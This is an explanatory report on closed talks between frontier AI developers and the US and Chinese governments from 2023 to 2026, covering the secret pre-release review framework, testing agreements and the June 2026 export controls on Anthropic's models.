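# Private Talks Between Frontier AI Developers and the US and Chinese Governments: Secrecy, Scrutiny and Proposals for Openness

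## What the private talks are and how public rule-making normally works

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models deal regularly with the US and Chinese governments, and much of that contact is private. Officials and company staff discuss how to test a model before its release, who may use it first, whether the company may export it, and what the government will ask of the industry as a whole. In the United States, talks in 2026 produced a written procedure for government review of new models, the "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The White House showed it only to participating companies, and much of the current argument about secrecy concerns that decision.

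### Who is talking, and about what

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual American examples, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are Chinese ones. Lawmakers have found it hard to turn this loose description into a legal test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety reporting, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

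California's threshold of 10^26 operations is already dated. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below it, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, took this as bad news for any international agreement that relies on counting computing power. A company that has crossed the threshold once still counts as a frontier developer in California, but an individual model can be very capable and fall below it. Federal officials instead use a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations, and a model that passes is a "covered frontier model".

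Closed bilateral talks are meetings or correspondence between a government and one developer, or a few invited developers, with no public record of what was said. "Bilateral" here means between a government and a company, not between Washington and Beijing. There are at least four kinds of these talks.

One kind of private talk is consultation on a draft policy. Before the White House finished its AI framework, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave officials feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Another is testing by agreement, in which a developer lets government evaluators examine a model that the public cannot yet use. This is the main form of pre-release review, which is any government examination of a model before its public launch.

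Bargaining over one company's product is tenser than commenting on a draft, because a company whose product is off the market has less room to refuse. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, which effectively took both models off the market. The government then worked with the company on security before the models became available again.

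The last kind is the regulator's summons, in which officials call in a company to explain itself. Chinese regulators use it routinely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia is better known for chips than for models, but the case is a good example of a summons. The regulator announced the meeting and its subject but published no transcript.

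### Three things that can be secret

People who complain about "secret talks" may be objecting to different things. A government can hide that a meeting took place and who attended. It can disclose the meeting but hide what was said. Or it can hide the resulting rule, meaning the text that companies will follow, whether or not it is legally binding.

One meeting shows that a talk, what is said in it and the rule it concerns can be secret to different degrees. On August 4, 2026, White House staff went through the completed framework with invited companies. The meeting itself was widely known, and Forlini's sources named Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. Little of the conversation came out. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that, according to sources who did not elaborate, open-source models came up. None of the framework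 was made public, and companies without an invitation did not know what was in it.

The distinction matters because an argument for one kind of secrecy may not support another. Executives might well speak more frankly about a security flaw if no minutes will be published, but that does not justify keeping the procedure they helped to write confidential. That would need its own reason, such as that the text would help an attacker.

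### The offices involved

The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), one of four US offices that recur in this report, is the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity policy. It ran the framework talks. In May 2026 it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned presidential order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Information. Schwartz and Palazzolo of The Information named ONCD as the host of the August 4 review.

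The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, and it also defends classified government networks. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and others. The order also introduces the term "trusted partner" for an organisation cleared to use a covered model before its general release.

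The other two offices are in the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot block a release. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has coercive power because it administers export controls and licenses the export of controlled technology.

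In China, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and is a main regulator of AI services offered to the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets industrial policy for software, telecommunications and electronics, and helps set technical standards. The Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade and investment, including China's export controls. All these offices, in both countries, also have to deal with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these models once they are released, so any bargaining has to happen before release.

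### The ordinary routes to scrutiny

US law offers outsiders several ways to find out what government and industry are doing together, and to object.

The best-known form of public rule-making is notice and comment. An agency that wants to issue a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final version. The comments usually go on a public docket, where readers can compare what a company asked for with what it got.

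The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The agency may withhold material under nine exemptions, including those for classified information, confidential business information and internal deliberations. A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency will then often have to file a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

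The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) may apply when officials seek collective advice from an outside group. It requires many such groups to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep public records, and it calls for members with a fair balance of viewpoints.

Lobbying reports are less detailed. Companies and firms that employ registered lobbyists file quarterly reports listing the issues they worked on, the money involved and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. These can show that a developer lobbied the Commerce Department about export controls, but not which official it met or what it asked for.

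Congressional committees can investigate on their own by holding hearings, often in public, demanding documents, and subpoenaing officials and executives. How aggressively they investigate depends a good deal on which party controls the committee.

Finally, a person or company harmed by a final agency decision can ask a court to set it aside as unlawful or arbitrary. The agency must then defend the decision on the record it had at the time, and that record can reveal correspondence the public had not seen.

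China also publishes many draft rules for public comment, as the CAC did in April 2023 with its draft measures on generative AI.

Notice and comment is designed for binding rules, but much of what US officials and frontier developers worked out between 2023 and the spring of 2026 was voluntary. What the public saw depended largely on what the participants chose to release.

### The American pattern, 2023 to May 2026

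On May 4, 2023, Vice President Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The White House (2023) published a summary that listed fourteen participants, ten officials and the four executives, and named three topics: openness about AI systems, ways of evaluating them, and their security against attack. The summary described the conversation itself only as a "frank and constructive discussion". A later White House fact sheet mentioned a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity, held at the companies' request, in one sentence that gave no date or names.

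That fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced the first concrete result. On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to help outsiders find and report flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. The White House said it had consulted twenty other countries. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

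In 2023 the government published the final commitments, but the drafts and negotiations stayed private. The commitments were set out in a document separate from the fact sheet, and Digital Watch keeps a copy under the title *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023). Anyone could hold a company to the wording, though no court would enforce it. These commitments are the closest precedent for the 2026 framework, which is also voluntary and grew out of private meetings.

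Congress held its own closed meeting that autumn. On September 13, 2023, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, brought 22 technology executives, union leaders, civil rights advocates and other experts, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, to the first of nine "AI Insight Forums". More than 65 senators attended, according to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, and none could ask questions. Reporters saw only the start, an NPR correspondent who was there told Connecticut Public (2023).

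Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for making law. In Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), an NPR report, she asked why the press was barred and complained that senators were "to sit there and ask no questions". Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington also did not understand why the session was closed, but she found it helpful.

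The four senators who ran the series, known as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wrote afterwards that they chose the format because they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talk to one another, to complement ordinary committee hearings. They also published the names of the more than 150 participants, with links to their written statements. The public learned what was said in the forums only through official remarks, leaks and what participants told reporters. The day before the first forum, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned industry figures and experts on AI legislation in an open hearing, for which there is a full transcript.

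Even a list of names alone is useful. Miller used one to count 21 guests at the ninth forum, on national security, and noted that two civil society groups and one union were there alongside many technology and defence companies. Such a count is a first check for regulatory capture, in which an industry acts to shift regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, but it cannot show that capture happened.

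The testing agreements are the longest-running arrangements. The US government announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on August 29, 2024, in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute, which later became CAISI, would get access to major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

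On May 5, 2026, CAISI added national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had already renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified the older agreements as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give evaluators models with safeguards reduced or removed, to show what the models can do without them. Some of the work can take place in classified settings.

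The government disclosed that the agreements exist, who signed them and roughly what they are for. The announcements paraphrase the terms, and no full text of any agreement appears to be public. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but its announcement did not list the models or the findings. The evaluated companies have published some findings themselves. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security fixes that followed from CAISI's tests.

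## How the US framework for reviewing new models was negotiated

When CAISI signed its May 2026 agreements, the White House was already considering a wider system of review. Officials were worried about the cyber capabilities of the newest models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. In late April ONCD held two meetings on the subject, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups, according to two sources cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). ONCD was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use. Within weeks officials had drafted a broader plan to review the most capable models before their developers released them to anyone.

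### The drafts of May 2026

The draft order that Trump rejected in May proposed a voluntary review, according to the leaked text, which Gizmodo printed in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Developers could give the government access for up to 90 days, and a separate clause ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the order Trump later signed. This contradicts a common account that the White House began with a mandatory 90-day review and retreated to a voluntary 30-day one. The Next Web, for example, described the draft as mandatory.

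The administration floated a mandatory federal review and then distanced itself from the idea in early May, according to E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. So the White House dropped the requirement before industry saw the draft, and cut the window from 90 days to 30 only after Trump had refused to sign. No text of a mandatory version has surfaced, and officials may never have written one.

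Most of the industry had very little time to review the draft. Officials began giving companies details on the evening of Tuesday, May 19. The next day they invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to an Oval Office signing on Thursday afternoon. They canceled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their flights. In explaining the cancellation, *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) gives most weight to a call to Trump from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. One official said the call had "derailed" the signing.

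Sacks had attended official briefings that week and indicated he would not oppose the framework, Fortune (2026) reported. According to a Politico story that Fortune cited, he later told Trump that the voluntary reviews could become a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make them compulsory. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Gizmodo relayed another explanation, that the top chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

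Other objections were more practical. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade site that summarised reporting by Politico and Axios, listed Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as opponents of parts of the draft and OpenAI as a supporter. Some critics feared that a 90-day window would delay products or stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Others doubted that the Treasury, which the draft gave a leading role, knew enough about evaluating AI. Days before the planned signing, however, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged Trump to require testing.

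Work on the order soon resumed. A records list that the government later produced in a lawsuit includes a seven-page draft dated May 24, three days after the cancelled ceremony, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Trump signed the final version on June 2 without a ceremony.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identified two notable changes from the May draft. One was the shorter window, which some industry officials had wanted to cut further, to 14 days. The other added the Secretary of Commerce to the consultation chain, whereas the draft had gone directly to the director of NIST. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" and thought the rest of the order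 was much the same. Apart from those two changes, the section on frontier models is indeed almost word for word the text that Trump had refused to sign.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order concerns defending the government's own computer systems. Section 3 deals with frontier models and gave agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. The Federal Register text puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cyber-defence agency, CISA). They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others.

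Section 3(a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to set the threshold for covered frontier models. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The tests cover only cyber operations, so a model whose only danger was that it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

Section 3(b) provides for the framework itself. It would let a developer do three things:

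- ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure;
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

The order directs agencies to design this framework "with AI developers", so private consultation with the industry was part of the president's instructions. The order has no equivalent provision for outside researchers, smaller software companies or the public.

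Under the order, the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". News reports often describe this window as the last 30 days before public release, but public release comes after the partners' early access, for which the order sets no length. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another three weeks, the public launch would come 51 days after officials first got the model.

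Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but section 5 expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The export controls on Anthropic's models that same month rested on such powers. Under section 5, no one has a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue over a designation it thought mistaken.

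On the day of the signing, the White House wrote on social media, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (Fortune, 2026). That matched the order's text, which nonetheless left much for officials to settle later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the order did not itself define a covered frontier model and provided no new money. The law firm A&O Shearman noted that it contained no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order on balance, thought that choosing the partners would give officials a way "to pick winners and losers".

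They also questioned whether CAISI had enough staff to review every model that might be waiting. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, had pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

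### GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was already operating when the White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, twelve days after the deadline, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, and open-source software providers take part.

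GOLD EAGLE deals with flaws in ordinary software. When many organisations use AI to search for weaknesses, they may scan the same systems, report the same flaw several times or leave a serious flaw waiting behind trivial ones. The clearinghouse is meant to verify and rank reported flaws, and to coordinate scanning and the distribution of patches. The law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), describes participation as voluntary. Another firm, McDonald Hopkins, in *Gold Eagle Initiative*, noted that the system was not open to the public and its workings were still unclear.

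The clearinghouse is separate from the review of new models, but the two could well overlap. A bank or a power company with early access to a covered model might use it to find flaws in its own systems and report them to GOLD EAGLE. It is not public whether officials have arranged for this, or on what terms companies join. The government has said that GOLD EAGLE needs certain statutory protections, which were due to come before Congress for renewal as early as September 30, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Protect Democracy is a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE.

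### The talks of July

By the start of July, the government was negotiating with AI companies over how they would release new models. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, relayed a Financial Times report that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access in the United States and abroad. The talks had already gone beyond the order, which does not mention access abroad. The Financial Times said an announcement could come within a week, but the White House did not confirm that the framework was finished until a month later.

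Around mid-July, ONCD sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits. The Information reported this, citing three people, and 杨 relayed the account in Chinese in *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*. Neither the draft nor the edits are public, so it is hard to tell whether the edits changed the outcome.

The same article mentions a rival plan for an independent AI regulator, modelled on the body that polices American stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was helping to develop the plan. The industry would fund the regulator, which would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic and OpenAI had by then complained publicly about the government's involvement in their releases.

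Officials were already reviewing models from the companies that were editing the framework before it was in place. They worked with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said on July 21 that it had given the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini.

Outsiders still knew very little about the framework at the end of July. On July 29, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary as open questions. The finished seven-page document is dated July 31.

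### The meetings of August 4

On Monday, August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". An official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but gave no details of the contents. The official who spoke to Axios added that the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but those discussions concerned next steps. Only those three companies are known to have commented on the text before it was completed.

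The White House held the staff-level meetings the next day. Forlini's sources said "a variety of smaller companies" attended, along with the five large ones already named. An article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also names Google as a participant in the process. Both lists are partial, and neither includes xAI, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May.

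Accounts differ on how many small companies took part. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (The Next Web, 2026) cites a September Semafor report that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. The accounts are compatible if a few small firms attended and most did not, but none of the reports names a small company that attended.

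There was also some doubt about whether the text was final. Forlini described it as the current draft, and attendees discussed holding another event. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the proposed arrangement. The document's July 31 date fits the White House's statement that it had finished on time.

The most important detail to leak concerned open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said that the review would not apply to them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the same from several sources, who said that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art".

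Officials must have added the exclusion while writing the framework, because the order's definition depends on cyber capability, however a company distributes the model. Dahlkamp and colleagues observed that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones, which may explain the choice. If the leaked definition is correct, a developer that intends to publish a model's weights cannot volunteer the model for review, even if it would cross the NSA's threshold. The developer also cannot recall the model once the weights are published.

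Three sources told Axios that the White House planned to keep the framework's text from outsiders. The order does not require this. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and leaves open whether to publish it. On August 3, the White House official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

### How a review is understood to work

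Together, the order, the leaks and the government's list of records outline the process from a developer's first approach to the public launch. The table separates what the order sets out from what is known only through reporting or the list of records.

| Stage | Set by the order | Reported by the press or listed in government records | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered | Companies want an answer early, according to Axios | Which office handles the request |
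| Designation | The NSA's director decides, after classified cyber tests | Only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks count, according to Axios | The threshold, and the meaning of "state of the art" |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Officials were already reviewing models in June and July, according to Forlini | Who runs the tests, and what follows from a bad result |
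| Choice of partners | The developer and the government choose together | Officials have emailed developers the names of cleared partners, according to Bot Mutiny | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Partners' early access | Its purpose is secure innovation and stronger defence of critical infrastructure | No details | How long it lasts, and what partners must report |
| General release | Section 3 creates no licence or clearance | No details | What officials do if they object |

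The choice of partners is the best documented of these stages. The government's list includes 28 records, nearly all emails to AI developers, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that ONCD received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which to clear, though the list does not show how many they turned down.

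These emails date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still clearing them afterward. Protect Democracy also asserted in its September complaint that new models were going through the review at that time.

Much less is known about the government's own period of access. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face detailed questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also warned that federal systems holding this information could attract attackers. Some of the agencies that examine a model before release may also want to use it, because the president told national security agencies in a June 5 memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

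### What the White House has not disclosed

The threshold is secret because the order classifies the process that sets it. The other gaps result from the decision not to publish the framework. The White House has issued no list of participating companies, and the names in the press come from anonymous sources. It has also not named the covered models or the trusted partners. When Axios asked about their possible role as partners, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply.

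The consequences of refusing are also unclear. The order contains no penalty, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the scheme would have gaps if major developers stayed out. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, thought participation might be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The framework's text might settle whether refusal has any formal effect, but not how officials would treat a company that refused. After the export controls on Anthropic, developers have some reason to be cautious about refusing.

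The White House also has not identified one official as responsible for the whole process. The order gives the design work to three departments and has the NSA's director designate models. The Congressional Research Service's list of tasks puts the NSA first for benchmarking and pre-release access, and the Treasury first for a framework through which companies disclose their models. ONCD, which has only a consulting role in the order, ran the talks and received the customer lists. A developer that disagreed with a decision might not know which office to contact.

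### The status in December 2026

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it again. At the end of that month the White House announced another voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after a roundtable with Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The agreement centres on independent audits and companies' internal controls, and Duball does not suggest that it replaced the framework.

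On October 30, ONCD told Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued under FOIA, that it would withhold the framework and every other record it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government had reached an agreement with the nonprofit over the documents in September. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the case documents it reviewed for its November 6 report, the latest detailed account of the framework's status.

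As of early December, there is no confirmed release of the framework or confirmed leak of its full text, though people who attended the meetings or heard about them have leaked descriptions of its contents. It is unclear whether officials have revised the document. The government's list contains only the July 31 version, but it might omit a later revision because Protect Democracy had asked for the text completed by August 1.

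## US government dealings with single companies: Anthropic and OpenAI

While the framework was in draft, officials also dealt with the two leading American developers separately. In June 2026 they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon over a contract.

### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. The government knew the release was coming. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that government testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks and that, according to a source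 close to Anthropic, officials had not objected to the launch.

On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Two sources familiar with Amazon said that Jassy raised the jailbreak on a call about something else, and that White House officials then urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was answering a government request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*).

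Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls on June 12 with senior officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and did not remove the safeguards as a whole. On one call, Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026).

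Axios' Anthropic source said the 90-minute deadline came by telephone at 1 p.m., hours before any written order, though news reports often attach it to the export-control order itself. The source also said the caller gave no details of the threat. The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company, while a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei at about noon.

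The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

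The company announced the directive that evening, but the government did not publish it. Reuters saw a copy on June 15, and Bloomberg published the letter the next day.

### How an export order can go privately to one company

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice and comment. BIS had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, sometimes before broader public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

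These letters also get less review inside the government. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications but do not have to sign off on these letters. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review.

The letter cited a regulation on exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Commerce had relied on a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreign nationals. Before the letter leaked, lawyers could only guess at its legal basis. Just Security discussed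 the power to send such letters over weapons of mass destruction, but Commerce had not relied on that power.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives the model's replies, not its weights. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cited three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

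Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government's legal case and thought the export-control framework at least plausible on its face, since some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the directive struck down, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

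Members of Congress knew little more than the public. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

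Those questions were central to the dispute. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. Amazon had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted to it.

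A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government published no evaluation with the order, so outsiders cannot tell whose findings it was based on.

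The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later added about 50 more. Among them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the order to concern about China. If that was the main reason, much of the public argument about the jailbreak did not address it.

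### Anthropic's terms for getting the models back

Senior Anthropic technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on June 15, but the talks ended without an agreement, Dawn reported, citing Reuters. Lutnick first eased the restrictions on June 26, in another private letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex and let the company's own foreign employees use the model again. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure but did not name them. Lutnick could change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed off the market.

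Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on procedures for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

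Anthropic's own account was more detailed. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff to help them and a "significant" amount of computing power. It also promised to show the government its reports on hacking threats before publishing them. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

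The public therefore knows a fair amount about how the episode ended, mostly because Anthropic chose to explain it and reporters obtained letters. Neither Anthropic's account nor the letters show how Commerce decided that the risk was now acceptable. The new filter dealt with one technique, and Anthropic still expected people to find other jailbreaks.

### OpenAI and the limited release of GPT-5.6

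OpenAI agreed to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 before the model went on sale. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. ONCD and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of partners, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 24, Altman also spoke to Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic twelve days earlier and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved OpenAI's model.

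OpenAI launched the limited preview on June 26, giving about 20 companies access. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

No agency published an order or cited a legal authority. The main public document is OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which acknowledged the government's request and described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list, but Axios reported that the government approved the companies, a much larger role. OpenAI did not name the partners or publish the request.

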